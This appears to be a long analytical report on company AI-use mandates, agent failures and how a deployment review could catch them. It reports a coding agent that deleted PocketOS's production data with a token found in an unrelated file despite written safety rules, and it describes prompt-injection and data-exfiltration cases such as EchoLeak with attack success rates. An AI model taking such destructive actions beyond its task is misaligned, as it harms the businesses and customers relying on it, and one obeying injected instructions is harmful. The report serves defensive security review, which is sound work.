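At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that ranked the top 250 token users among more than 85,000 employees and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that total use passed 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The top user averaged 281 billion, which could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million at the list price of Claude Opus 4.6. Some employees kept agents working for hours to raise their totals.

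Meta's management did not run the leaderboard, and the company told Fortune that the leaderboard's creator had taken it down without being asked. But Meta had already made "AI-driven impact" part of performance reviews and had a separate official dashboard of engineers' token use. A long-serving engineer speculated to Orosz that the real aim may have been to generate examples for training Meta's next coding model. If so, that would explain why a company might tolerate so much waste.

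The security risk from this competition depends on what the wasted activity can access. The Microsoft engineer also raised token counts by asking an AI questions that the documentation already answered, which is wasteful but mostly harmless. An agent running unnecessary tasks inside workplace software is more dangerous. It can follow a hostile instruction or delete something important, and the company takes that risk for no benefit.

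In spring 2026, Amazon widely deployed MeshClaw, an internal product for building agents. The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards* reports that these agents can trigger code deployments, sort email and work in Slack. Employees told the Financial Times that colleagues were using MeshClaw for unnecessary tasks to increase their token counts, according to an excerpt in Slashdot's *Amazon Employees Are 'Tokenmaxxing' Due To Pressure To Use AI Tools* (2026). "There is just so much pressure to use these tools," one said. Amazon had told employees that token statistics would not count in performance evaluations, but several believed that managers were watching the statistics anyway.

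These accounts are the best evidence that a mandate increased a company's exposure. Employees said pressure from management led people to run unnecessary agents that had access to important systems. But there are no reports that one of those agents caused a failure. The timing also rules out a connection to the Amazon failures in the table. MeshClaw's wide rollout began only a few weeks before the Financial Times report in May, and Amazon began tracking tokens on leaderboards in 2026, after the Cost Explorer interruption.

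Amazon then closed its leaderboard, Kirorank. Treadwell, the senior vice president who had co-signed the Kiro memo, said it had pushed up costs and told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI" (HCAMag's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'*). Amazon began judging whether engineers regularly produce useful code with AI by a measure called "normalised deployments", according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (卜's *亚马逊之后，Meta也限制AI使用量了*). This measure is harder to inflate with pointless prompts. But if it counts changes that reach live systems, it rewards engineers for making more of the changes that can cause outages.

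Meta changed direction too. In April its technology chief, Bosworth, wrote that "token usage alone" was not a measure of impact. By then, or soon afterwards, employees had used 73.7 trillion tokens in just over 30 days (The Decoder, *Meta shifts from tokenmaxxing to token managing*). In June a memo to about 6,000 staff announced real-time tracking, budgets, limits and alerts for unusual spending (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Plans to Crack Down on Employee Token Use*, 2026). *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Uber and AT&T also capped employees' AI use, and Microsoft had introduced limits by August (Moore, *'Tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for'*, 2026). Most of the more than 50 companies interviewed for SemiAnalysis' *Tokenbudgeting* had a hard cap, and the examples ranged from $250 to about $2,000 per employee each month.

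The companies introduced these limits mainly to save money, so the limits aren't evidence that they thought the earlier targets were unsafe. A spending limit can still help with security. Shopify, whose chief executive wrote the best-known AI mandate, has "circuit breakers" that can cut off an employee's AI access when spending jumps within a day. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, told Orosz that the circuit breakers had caught runaway agents and exposed bugs in Shopify's infrastructure. So a company can push its staff to use AI and still have a working safeguard. But a spending limit stops an agent only after it has used a lot of tokens, and an agent can do serious damage with a single command that uses very few.

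### PocketOS: a deletion without a known mandate

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database in nine seconds. The founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was working on a test copy of the system when a login credential didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The deletion required a token, which the agent found in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete production data. Railway's software carried out the command immediately, without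 requiring confirmation.

Crane believed that the backups were gone as well, because Railway stored them in the same volume. The latest copy he could restore was three months old. Customers were arriving to collect cars that Saturday, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Railway later recovered the data. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, explains that the company also keeps backups at another site and that the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that the data was apparently fully restored. The deletion still caused an outage and the loss of a day's work.

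Crane wrote that Railway had no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds of token, including one restricted to a single project, but concedes that Railway's set-up process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave the token too much access. Crane may have been wrong about which options existed, but a customer in a hurry would still have ended up with an overly powerful token. Railway has since changed the command that the agent used so that customers have 48 hours to undo a deletion, as they already did on its website.

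Crane relies heavily on the agent's "confession", a list of the safety rules it had broken. A model writes such an explanation afterwards, in response to a question, so it is weak evidence of why the agent ran the command. It matters more that PocketOS's project settings already contained explicit safety rules. As with the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails, those rules were text in the model's input, and nothing outside the model enforced them.

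Crane does not mention a usage target or any other order to use AI. He blames Cursor, Railway, and an industry that connects agents to production faster than it builds protections. That is commercial pressure on vendors, not pressure from managers on employees.

The PocketOS deletion resembles the Cost Explorer interruption at Amazon, where management was pushing engineers to use Kiro. In both cases the agent had permission to destroy something in production, chose to do so to solve a smaller problem, and needed nobody's approval. The PocketOS case shows that such a failure can happen without a mandate, but it can't show whether mandates make such failures more common.

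### The alternatives to a mandate

A common argument for pushing approved AI tools is that banning AI tools sends employees to unapproved ones. A survey of 2,000 people by the security company BlackFog (2026) found that 86% used AI tools at work at least weekly. More than a third admitted using free versions of company-approved tools, which may store data under weaker terms. SC Media's *Shadow AI use poses significant risk to businesses, new research reveals* reports that in the same research, 58% used unapproved tools and 63% thought it acceptable to use AI without the IT department's approval.

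TechRadar's *Is shadow AI a threat to your business?* reports that senior leaders were more likely than junior staff to put speed ahead of security. This suggests that a ban would be hard to enforce, since some of the people responsible for it would be tempted to ignore it. It also suggests that pressure to work quickly may explain some risky behaviour. BlackFog describes employees using unapproved tools to meet deadlines, and deadlines can have this effect whether or not anyone has ordered staff to use AI.

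The argument is persuasive against a ban, but a company can also approve a safe tool and let employees decide when to use it, as the hospital group in Liverpool did with Copilot Chat. A usage target could push people back towards unapproved tools if the approved one is poor and the target counts the use of any AI tool. Trend Micro makes a related claim in its announcement, without giving figures, that security teams who can only react to rollout decisions from above often end up with workarounds and more unapproved tools.

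Amazon attributes the Cost Explorer interruption to an ordinary access-control mistake. In the model above, that explanation means $c$ was too low. If the control had worked, Amazon could have doubled its engineers' use of Kiro without this interruption.

The misconfigured role explains why the deletion succeeded, but it doesn't settle whether the mandate mattered. No company has perfect controls, and while $c$ is below 100%, every additional action is another chance for a mistake to get through. Pressure to use agents may help explain why an agent was using the role, though nobody has shown that pressure played a part in this case.

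### What the incident counts measure

Several companies have tried to count AI failures, and people often cite their figures when arguing about rushed adoption. The largest collection is from the data security company Cyera. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) started with 7,246 public reports dated from September 2023 to May 2026, drawn from incident databases, security news and online discussions. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and group the reports, then reviewed them by hand. They considered 344 relevant to businesses. In 188 of these, by their definition, an autonomous AI system directly harmed a company's production systems with no attacker involved.

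The count of 188 incidents is not fully reliable. The three categories in the breakdown contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which add up to 218. Some incidents may belong to more than one category, but Halamish and Tokarev don't say so. Their chart of the largest category shows 69 deletions, while their text gives 65. Some of their examples also don't obviously fit a definition based on a company's production systems, including robotaxis that stopped in traffic and individual users' complaints about Claude Code, one of which concerned a transfer between the user's own cryptocurrency wallets.

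The paper also omits Amazon's explanation when describing the Cost Explorer interruption. It says that the PocketOS agent deleted the backups, but doesn't mention that Railway had recovered the data a month earlier. Its count is still useful evidence that agents make destructive mistakes at many organisations, and it acknowledges that dramatic, public incidents are overrepresented.

Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, then a sharp rise from December. They attribute the rise to companies letting agents act unattended, which is plausible. But more people were also using coding agents, journalists were giving more attention to the agents' mistakes, and Amazon's and Meta's mandates took effect around the same time. A count of public reports can't separate these explanations.

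Surveys don't rely on press coverage, but they have other problems. The 65% figure quoted earlier comes from *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), for which the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit security organisation, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January. Token Security sponsored the survey and helped write the questions, while the alliance's analysts interpreted the answers.

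A later survey by BlackFog, which sells software that stops data from leaving a company, covered 400 IT security decision makers in the UK and US, all at companies with more than 500 employees. *BlackFog warns approved AI tools expose sensitive data* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that 47% had had sensitive data exposed through AI tools. Of the organisations with an incident, 77% said a company-approved tool was involved. *Half of Security Leaders Report Sensitive Data Exposure* (Coker, 2026) describes the 77% as a share of incidents, but the quoted statement from BlackFog's chief executive supports Mitchell's version. The figure doesn't show that approved tools are riskier, because employees may use them more and security staff can probably detect leaks through them more easily.

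| Sponsor | People surveyed | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals | An incident related to AI agents in the past year | 65% |
| BlackFog | 400 IT security decision makers | Exposure of sensitive data through an AI tool | 47% |
| WitnessAI | 300 enterprise decision makers | Having investigated an AI-related incident in the past year | 86% |

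Channel Dive reports the WitnessAI figure. With random samples of these sizes, chance would usually move each result by no more than about five percentage points, so the gaps reflect differences in the questions and the respondents. "Investigated an incident" could include a false alarm. Even two Cloud Security Alliance surveys differ. The one sponsored by Zenity, an agent-security company, found that 47% had experienced a security incident involving an agent, compared with 65% in the one sponsored by Token Security.

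None of these counts compares companies with mandates to companies without them. Cyera collected only failures, so it has no group of companies where nothing went wrong, and it didn't record which companies had mandates. If it had, and found that 60% of these companies had a mandate, that would suggest a link only if fewer than 60% of all similar companies had one. The surveys do include organisations without incidents, but their published results don't separate organisations with mandates from those without.

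BlackFog's results come closest to a useful comparison. Among the 39% of respondents who said AI adoption was moving faster than they could govern it, only 27% had comprehensive controls, while 56% of the whole sample supported their AI policies with comprehensive technical controls. If both figures measure the same thing, about 75% of the remaining respondents had such controls. So rapid adoption and weak controls seem to occur together. But a security chief without controls is more likely to feel outpaced, however fast adoption is, and a company can adopt AI quickly without a mandate.

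### A study that could test the claim

A better study would follow similar companies, or similar teams within one company, before and after some of them received a mandate. Researchers would record when each target began and how strict it was, and count failures using definitions chosen in advance. They could then compare the change in the two groups:

$$\Delta = (F^{M}_{\text{after}} - F^{M}_{\text{before}}) - (F^{N}_{\text{after}} - F^{N}_{\text{before}})$$

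Here $F$ is the failure rate, $M$ marks teams with a mandate and $N$ marks teams without one. The subtraction removes changes that affect everyone, such as better models or a new security policy, but not changes that affect only one group. For example, if managers set targets mainly for teams that had just lost staff, researchers could mistake the effect of layoffs for the effect of the mandate. A company could avoid this by introducing a target to randomly chosen teams first.

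Researchers would need to measure failures per team and per AI action. A rise in failures per team with no change per action would mean the mandate caused more failures only by increasing use. A rise in both would suggest people were also using AI less safely. Researchers should also count failures from automatic system logs, because a team under pressure to show success with AI may report fewer of its own mistakes.

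Serious failures are rare, so a study testing whether mandates make them more likely would have to be large. Suppose 2% of teams have a serious failure in a normal year and a mandate doubles that to 4%. By a standard calculation, the study would need about 1,140 teams with a mandate and as many without one to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Only a very large company, or several companies working together, would have enough teams.

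A smaller study could measure the steps that lead to failures, because they are far more common than the failures themselves. It could track how long reviewers spend on each change, how often employees turn off approval requests, and how many unnecessary permissions they give to agents. Gong and colleagues had the kind of before-and-after data this requires, from a medical-device company that cut its monthly target from 200 queries to 100, but they examined how employees used the assistant, not security. Amazon and Meta could make a similar comparison with their own logs, since both increased and then eased the pressure on staff within about a year.

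## What a deployment review checks

In a deployment review, someone looks for weaknesses in an AI system before launch by checking, in a fixed order, its data, what it can do and how it is likely to fail. They repeat the check after each material change. A company can do this without knowing whether adoption mandates cause failures.

Three public documents cover most of what a reviewer should look for: guidance from the cyber agencies of five countries, a list of risks from a community of security specialists, and a rule of thumb from Meta. None of them is a complete procedure. OpenAI and Anthropic, which both sell agents, have published guides with more practical detail.

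### What the documents recommend

Six agencies wrote the joint guidance that CISA announced in May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). It sorts the risks of agents into five categories. Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its task needs, or when an attacker uses its stolen identity. Design and configuration risks come from a careless set-up, such as software that checks an agent's permissions at start-up and never again. Behaviour risks arise when an agent reaches its goal in a way nobody wanted. For example, an agent told to keep a system running might switch off security updates to avoid a restart. Structural risks come from connecting agents and tools, because one agent's false answer can become the next one's input. Accountability risks arise when nobody can work out what caused an action.

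The agencies also tell organisations to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Read literally, this rules out almost any assistant with access to a work mailbox. But they recommend safeguards for high-impact actions, such as human approval before an agent deletes critical records, so they evidently expect some organisations to use agents for riskier tasks.

OWASP (2025), a community best known for its lists of common flaws in web software, drew on more than 100 contributors for its list of the top ten risks in agentic applications. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) describes the entries. An outsider can take over an agent's goal, as in EchoLeak, or poison its memory so that the effect lasts into later sessions. An agent can misuse its tools, abuse an identity or privilege, run unexpected code, or load a compromised component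 from a supplier. Agents that work together can act on forged messages, or pass on a mistake until it becomes a large failure. People can approve something harmful because the agent explained it confidently, and "rogue" agents can conceal what they do or act on their own. OWASP (2026) later mapped its older list, which covers language-model applications in general, to this one.

TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* highlights "least agency", which means giving an agent only as much independence as a safe, limited task requires. Least privilege limits what an agent can open or change, and least agency also limits what it can do without asking.

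Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the lethal trifecta. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- [A] it processes untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change something or communicate externally

If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to approve what the agent does. Property C is broader than the trifecta's third condition because it covers changes such as deleting a file as well as sending data out.

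All three groups assume some attacks will succeed and want a person to approve dangerous actions. The agencies recommend filtering out hostile instructions but expect input controls to only "partially mitigate" the risks.

Meta's Rule of Two is quick to apply, but Meta warns that it doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. In one of Meta's examples, the rule allows a coding agent to change production systems with little human involvement as long as the agent reads only trusted material. The agencies would still require approval for the agent's high-impact actions, a requirement that a reviewer using only the Rule of Two could miss.

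They also accept different amounts of risk. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, is closer to Meta than to the agencies. In *Zero risk isn't the job* (2026), he argues that a security chief should make risk "legible and bounded", because staff respond to a flat refusal by using agents that the security team can't see or switch off. Anthropic benefits when security chiefs approve agents, but the surveys of unapproved AI use support his point about refusals.

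### Nine steps

| Step | Evidence the reviewer demands | Result that blocks launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the system and its owner | A named owner, the purpose, the model, the tools and the suppliers | Nobody is answerable for the system |
| 2. Map what it reads | Every source, with the people who can write to it | A source that outsiders can write to but the team treated as trusted |
| 3. List actions and permissions | An export of the account's real permissions, next to the task | Any power the task doesn't need |
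| 4. Find exfiltration channels | Every route out, including images, links and services that fetch addresses | An open route in a system that reads both private data and outsiders' text |
| 5. Place approval gates | A demonstration that each irreversible action waits for a person | The agent can finish such an action alone, or decide whether to ask |
| 6. Test with hostile input | Records of the attacks and of what stopped each one | Any forbidden action succeeds |
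| 7. Launch to a small group | Names, an end date, and conditions for expanding or withdrawing | A plan to give everyone access at once |
| 8. Log | One action traced from the request to its effect | Nobody can tell the agent's actions from the user's |
| 9. Rehearse shutdown and recovery | A timed drill, including a restored copy of the data | Access survives the shutdown, or the data doesn't come back |

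Logging and the off switch have to work before the small group starts its trial. The results of that trial and of the full drill determine whether the system can go to everyone else.

Step 1 should include trials. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends an inventory of both pilot and production agents that lists each agent's accountable owner and what the agent can access and do.

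Step 2 is easy to get wrong because a source inside the company can contain text from outside it. Clinton describes an Anthropic agent that helps with security incidents by reading production logs and internal Slack messages. His team recorded the agent's untrusted content as "none". That may be wrong, since logs often record text that outsiders send, such as the web address a visitor requested. Clinton doesn't say whether these logs contain such text, but a reviewer could find out by reading a few hundred lines.

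For step 3, OpenAI suggests finding the worst result an agent can complete before someone else has to decide. In its example, an agent that pays invoices notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount are within the agent's limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do. A list of permissions would not reveal this, so the reviewer has to compare each of the agent's powers with its task.

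In step 4, Clinton considers a list of permitted destinations to be the strongest control against prompt injection, as long as all traffic passes through a checkpoint the agent can't alter. The reviewer also has to check what each permitted service does with a request, because researchers got data out of Copilot through Teams and Bing, which were both permitted addresses.

Irreversible actions can be hard to recognise in step 5. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an assistant that reserved gym classes for its user further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's approval and could not undo the removal. The agencies advise that designers or operators, not the agent, should always decide which actions need approval.

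The person approving an action also needs to see what it will do. LatticeFlow's *OWASP / Agentic Top 10*, which pairs OWASP's ten risks with 41 controls, recommends a preview of the action and a plain summary of the risk, not written by the model, since a model that has followed a hostile instruction may also write a convincing reason for it. Where the task allows, removing an action is safer than requiring approval for it. Clinton advises anyone worried about an agent deleting a production database to remove the delete command from its tools, though he warns that an agent with a browser or a command line may find another way.

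Step 6 needs two kinds of test. The first measures how often hostile text fools the model. The second assumes the model has been fooled and checks what happens next. A tester can do this by sending the forbidden command directly through the agent's account. The second test is more informative because its result doesn't depend on the wording of an attack. It also avoids a problem the agencies raise, that a model may behave differently during evaluation.

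One of LatticeFlow's automated checks looks for standing instructions that tell an agent to distrust its input. These instructions are worth having, but they don't prove that a deployment is secure because, as at PocketOS, nothing outside the model enforces them.

For step 8, OpenAI's minimum log covers who started the task, which agent acted, the tool and destination, any approvals, and the result. The agencies add that the agent should not be able to write to its own logs. A supplier may not provide all this. Clinton discloses that Anthropic's formal audit logs do not capture activity in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, so customers have to set up separate logging.

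In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again advised organisations to have a way to interrupt or halt agents. OpenAI points out that halting an agent and revoking its access are separate operations. That difference mattered in the Context.ai breach, so the drill in step 9 has to include an attempt to use the agent's old token. OpenAI also recommends rehearsing an attempted transfer of sensitive data before giving an agent broad independence.

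### A worked example: the Norwood assistant

Suppose the company in the Norwood example wants to give its assistant to 200 account managers. The assistant reads each manager's mailbox, searches every shared file the manager can open, and sends email in the manager's name. The sales director has set a target of daily use by the end of the quarter.

In step 1, the head of sales operations agrees to be the owner. In step 2, the reviewer finds that anyone can send email to the mailbox, and that several clients can edit documents in shared folders the team had listed as internal. The export in step 3 shows that the assistant can also delete email and create calendar events, which nobody requested. In step 4, the reviewer finds three ways data can leave: the assistant can send an email, its answers can load an image from the web, and a calendar invitation can carry text to an outside guest.

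The reviewer blocks the launch because the assistant has all three of Meta's properties and can act without anyone's approval, so a stranger's email could make it forward the current price list.

### Why a filter is not enough

The supplier offers to add a filter that scans incoming email. Suppose each hostile email has a 1% chance of success with the filter on. If the trials are independent, the formula from the EchoLeak example gives $1-0.99^{500}$, or about a 99.3% chance that at least one of 500 emails succeeds. To bring that down to 1%, each email's chance of success would have to be about 1 in 50,000. To be 95% confident that a filter was that good, a tester would need to run roughly 150,000 test attacks and see every one fail.

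The 1% figure is illustrative but reasonable. Anthropic described a 1% success rate against browser agents as "meaningful risk". VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. At 0.5%, the chance of at least one success in 500 independent attempts is about 92%. For Opus 5, the 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts works out to about 49% over 500.

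Opus 5's result of zero successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios looks better, but The Decoder notes that it depended on additional software, part of which blocks dangerous actions before they run. Without that software, the rate was 3.7%. If each scenario counts as one trial, zero successes in 129 is also consistent with a true rate of about 2%.

The formula can overstate the danger of repeated attempts because it assumes they are independent, and real attempts are not. In one setting VentureBeat reports for Claude Opus 4.6, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th. Independent attempts would have made success practically certain by then. The formula can also understate the danger, because attackers learn. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), people got 123 injections past defences even at the strictest setting. Resistance also varies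 by model, and *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports remarkably low resistance in some capable open-weight models.

Defences outside the model have held up better. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) covers Progent, a program that checks an agent's tool calls against a policy. Attacks designed to get around Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for standard attacks. This evidence is limited because the evaluation used only one hand-written attack template, but *AutoDojo* (2026) found a similar result. Of five defences that had stopped nearly all fixed attacks, only Progent also withstood attacks that adapted to the defence.

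A 2.6% success rate would still be far too high for the Norwood assistant, so the company has to remove some of its powers.

### The redesign

Meta describes three ways to fix a similar email agent: letting it read mail only from trusted senders, removing its access to private data, or letting it send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked them. Account managers need the assistant to read clients' mail and contracts, so the company restricts sending.

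Manager approval alone would be a weak fix. Suppose 1% of hostile emails produce a bad draft and managers catch 90% of those drafts. Each hostile email then has a 0.1% chance of causing a leak, and 500 such emails have about a 39% chance of causing at least one leak. So the company also limits where drafts can be sent and which files the assistant can open.

| Path in the first design | Change | What managers lose |
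|---|---|---|
| Email to any address | The assistant can save drafts but can't send them, and can address them only to colleagues and the client's listed contacts | Automatic replies, and drafts to new contacts |
| Image or link in an answer | The chat window loads no outside images and removes links that the model wrote | Pictures and clickable links |
| Calendar invitation | The assistant has no calendar access | Booking meetings by asking |
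| A stranger's email reaches private files | The assistant handles unknown senders in a separate session with no files or other mail | Answers that combine a new enquiry with company records |
| One client's email reaches another client's files | The manager picks a client from a menu, and ordinary software opens only that client's mail and folder | Comparisons between clients |

A manager can still ask the model to summarise the Norwood contract and email Priya, but the model only drafts the email and the manager has to send it. A manager who wants to know whether Norwood pays more than similar clients will have to look that up.

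A stranger can no longer reach the price list or receive anything the assistant writes, but an attack through the client is still possible. Norwood's folder may contain the lowest price the company would accept, and someone who had taken over a Norwood employee's mailbox could hide an instruction to include that price in the next draft. The only safeguard is the manager's review of the draft, so the company should move such notes to a folder the assistant can't open. A hostile email could also still distort a summary, and Meta acknowledges that its rule doesn't prevent this.

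The new design satisfies the Rule of Two, because it sends nothing out without a person's approval. It probably doesn't satisfy the agencies' advice, because a client's contract is sensitive. The company can still reasonably go ahead, but someone has to make that decision openly.

The reviewer then tries to send an email through the assistant's account and confirms that the mail server rejects it. Twenty managers use the assistant for a month before the other 180 get it.

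### Who can stop a launch

The documents are least helpful on who can refuse a launch. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to define who owns the risk of an agent, but they don't say who has the power to refuse. OpenAI asks for an accountable owner and for approval before an agent gains more authority. Clinton writes that the people who accept a risk should have the authority to do so, and describes an executive risk council that supports this.

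None of this resolves the conflict of interest when the executive who can accept the risk has also set the usage target. At the Norwood company, the sales director could see that the redesign will reduce use by adding a click to every email, and accept the risk of the original design instead. The owner is not well placed to object, because they work in sales and also want the launch.

The power to block a deployment should belong to someone whose pay and performance review don't depend on how much staff use AI. In most companies that would be the head of security, with direct access to the chief executive or a board committee. A title alone may not protect that person from pressure, since many decision makers told Trend Micro they had felt pressured to approve AI.

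A security chief with an absolute veto has a reason to refuse too often, because they take the blame for a breach but get little credit for a useful tool. A better arrangement lets the chief executive overrule a block, but makes doing so uncomfortable by requiring a written decision that describes the risk, sets an end date and is copied to the board. The executive who set the target should not be able to overrule a block alone.

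Clinton advises security teams to start with the system under the most internal pressure to launch, and to look for conditions under which they would approve it. This is good advice because a sales director can do more with a condition such as "remove the send permission" than with a refusal. It works only if the launch waits until the company meets those conditions.

The company should suspend the target for anyone whose tool is still under review. Otherwise the 200 managers must either miss the target or use a tool the company hasn't checked.

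Stopping a running system should be much easier than blocking a launch. An engineer on call at night should be able to switch off an agent without asking anyone, and should not have to justify a false alarm to the director whose results it hurt. Restarting the agent can require approval from both its owner and the security team. OpenAI recommends writing down in advance who responds, how they stop the agent, and what has to happen before it resumes.

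### When a change requires a new review

OpenAI recommends a new review when an agent gets new tools, new data or more independence, or runs in a new environment. Some of these changes happen without any decision by the company using the agent. A supplier's update may allow a read-only connector to change records, for example, so OpenAI advises keeping new functions switched off until someone has reviewed them.

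A deployment review should also check any change of model. In November 2025, Clinton's team moved its incident agent from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause before the engineer arrived, then used Slack to ask another agent, which could write code, to prepare a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it reached production, so no harm resulted, and Anthropic has since made this a regular practice.

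The permissions had not changed, but the original review had treated Slack messages as a way to inform people. Once another agent could read and act on those messages, the first agent could use its permission to post them to request code changes. The reviewer could have found this in step 3 by asking which people and software read what the agent writes.

The agencies give a hypothetical example in which the same problem develops more slowly. A company checks a procurement agent's permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Over time, other agents start to trust the procurement agent's output. An attacker who compromises one of the procurement agent's minor tools can then alter contracts and approve payments.

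*Managing Malevolent AI Agents*, published by ISACA, a professional association for auditors, argues that periodic review can't work for systems that adapt, and that other software should check them continuously. It is right that a model's good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of how it will behave next month. But some of a review's findings last longer. If the Norwood assistant's account can't send email, that stays true whichever model the assistant uses, until someone changes the permission, and simple software can raise an alarm when that happens.

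Some changes need only some of the nine steps. For a new model, the company can rerun its stored attacks automatically and recheck what the agent's output can trigger. A new tool or data source requires repeating steps 2 to 6. For example, if the Norwood managers ask for calendar access to be restored, the reviewer has to consider that an invitation can send text to an outsider, and might allow only events without outside guests.

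## Which of the failures a review would have caught

A competent reviewer with the power to block a launch would probably have caught five of the twelve failures below, limited the damage in four and missed three. "Likely caught" means the review would have led to a change that prevented the failure. "Damage limited" means something would still have gone wrong, but with less data exposed or a faster recovery. In the third column, "both" means the company using the tool and the vendor that supplied it.

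| Case | Check that bears on it | Who could have run it | What was knowable beforehand | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Cost Explorer | Compare the agent's real permissions with its task | Amazon, which was also the vendor | Kiro worked with its operator's permissions | Likely caught |
| Amazon, shopping site | List the sources the AI tool reads | Amazon | Wikis go out of date, but not which page would matter | Likely missed |
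| Meta, forum agent | Put an approval gate on posts | Meta | The agent could post by itself | Likely missed |
| EchoLeak | Limit what the assistant reads and test every route out | Both | Images in answers could leak data | Damage limited |
| SearchLeak | Check whether trusted services fetch other addresses | Microsoft | Researchers had already used Teams this way | Likely caught |
| ForcedLeak | Limit the records the agent can open and check who owns each trusted domain | Both | Strangers could write long text into a field the agent read | Likely caught |
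| Samsung | Ask where pasted text goes | Samsung | OpenAI stored prompts and could not delete specific ones | Damage limited |
| Copilot and labelled emails | Ask about a labelled test email in every folder | Both | Sent Items keeps copies of confidential mail | Likely caught |
| McKinsey, Lilli | Send each endpoint a request without logging in | McKinsey | The documentation listed the endpoints | Likely caught |
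| Vercel | List the AI tools in use | Vercel | Employees could connect outside tools themselves | Likely missed |
| Salesloft Drift and Klue | Narrow what the token can read and where it works | Both | An outside vendor held a long-lived token | Damage limited |
| PocketOS | Restore a backup as a drill | Both | The age of the newest copy the company could restore | Damage limited |

### The hardest verdicts to defend

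Customers could not realistically have found EchoLeak's exact path, because it ran through several Microsoft defences whose workings they couldn't see. But a reviewer who listed Copilot's sources would have noticed that any stranger could write to the mailbox and that the same assistant could open private files. The customer could then have started with fewer users and closed old company-wide links, leaving less for an attacker to steal. Microsoft had a better chance of finding the path because it could test its own link filter and knew what each service on its trusted list did. Still, it had clearly tried to prevent this kind of theft, and a chain of small gaps is hard to foresee. Microsoft had less excuse for missing SearchLeak, because a public report had described the pattern a year earlier.

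A launch review would have missed the Vercel breach because one employee connected the tool on their own and nobody proposed a launch. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) describes a similar gap. Agents that staff build inside customer databases and project trackers often run on employees' credentials and bypass the company's controls. If Vercel had blocked unreviewed applications in Google Workspace, the employee's attempt to connect the tool could have started a review.

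Meta's reviewer would probably have objected to an agent that could post without approval, but even if approval had been required, the engineer could easily have approved the wrong answer. A review of the agent would not normally cover another employee's power to open restricted data. Similarly, in the shopping-site failure, a reviewer could have listed the internal wiki as a source but would have had no way to tell which page would mislead an engineer months later.

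Samsung's managers already knew the risk, since they had banned ChatGPT to avoid leaks. A review could have persuaded them to limit prompt length on the day they lifted the ban instead of after the leaks, though staff could still have pasted in short pieces of code.

For PocketOS, a restore drill would have been more useful than the obvious check, an export of the agent's permissions. The export might well have missed the token that the agent found in an unrelated file. A drill would have shown how old the newest restorable copy was.

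Of the failures rated "likely caught", McKinsey's is the least certain, because earlier tests reportedly missed the flaw. The rating assumes that someone tests every endpoint without logging in, and does so again if the system moves to the open internet.

### Allowing for hindsight

It is easy to pick the right check once the failure is public. A fairer test is whether the check was already standard practice.

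Least privilege passes that test easily. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* traces it to a set of security principles from 1975. The set also includes fail-safe defaults, under which a system refuses access unless someone has granted it. Without any new theory of AI, reviewers at Amazon, Salesforce or Drift's customers could have asked why a program was able to do more than its job required. Separating database commands from users' text is also a long-established remedy, but Lilli's developers did it only in part.

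A second person's approval is a slightly weaker case. Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access only after the Cost Explorer interruption, though the Financial Times' report suggests such review was already customary there.

Checks for prompt injection are newer. Willison named the attack in 2022, and researchers were demonstrating data theft through chatbots by 2023, so the danger was public well before Aim Labs reported EchoLeak in January 2025. But Meta's Rule of Two and OWASP's list for agents came out later that year, and the five countries' guidance followed in 2026. Reddy and Gujral recommend least privilege and continuous adversarial testing as lessons from EchoLeak. Least privilege was already old advice. It would be unfair to blame an ordinary customer for not doing continuous adversarial testing in early 2025, but reasonable to expect it of Microsoft.

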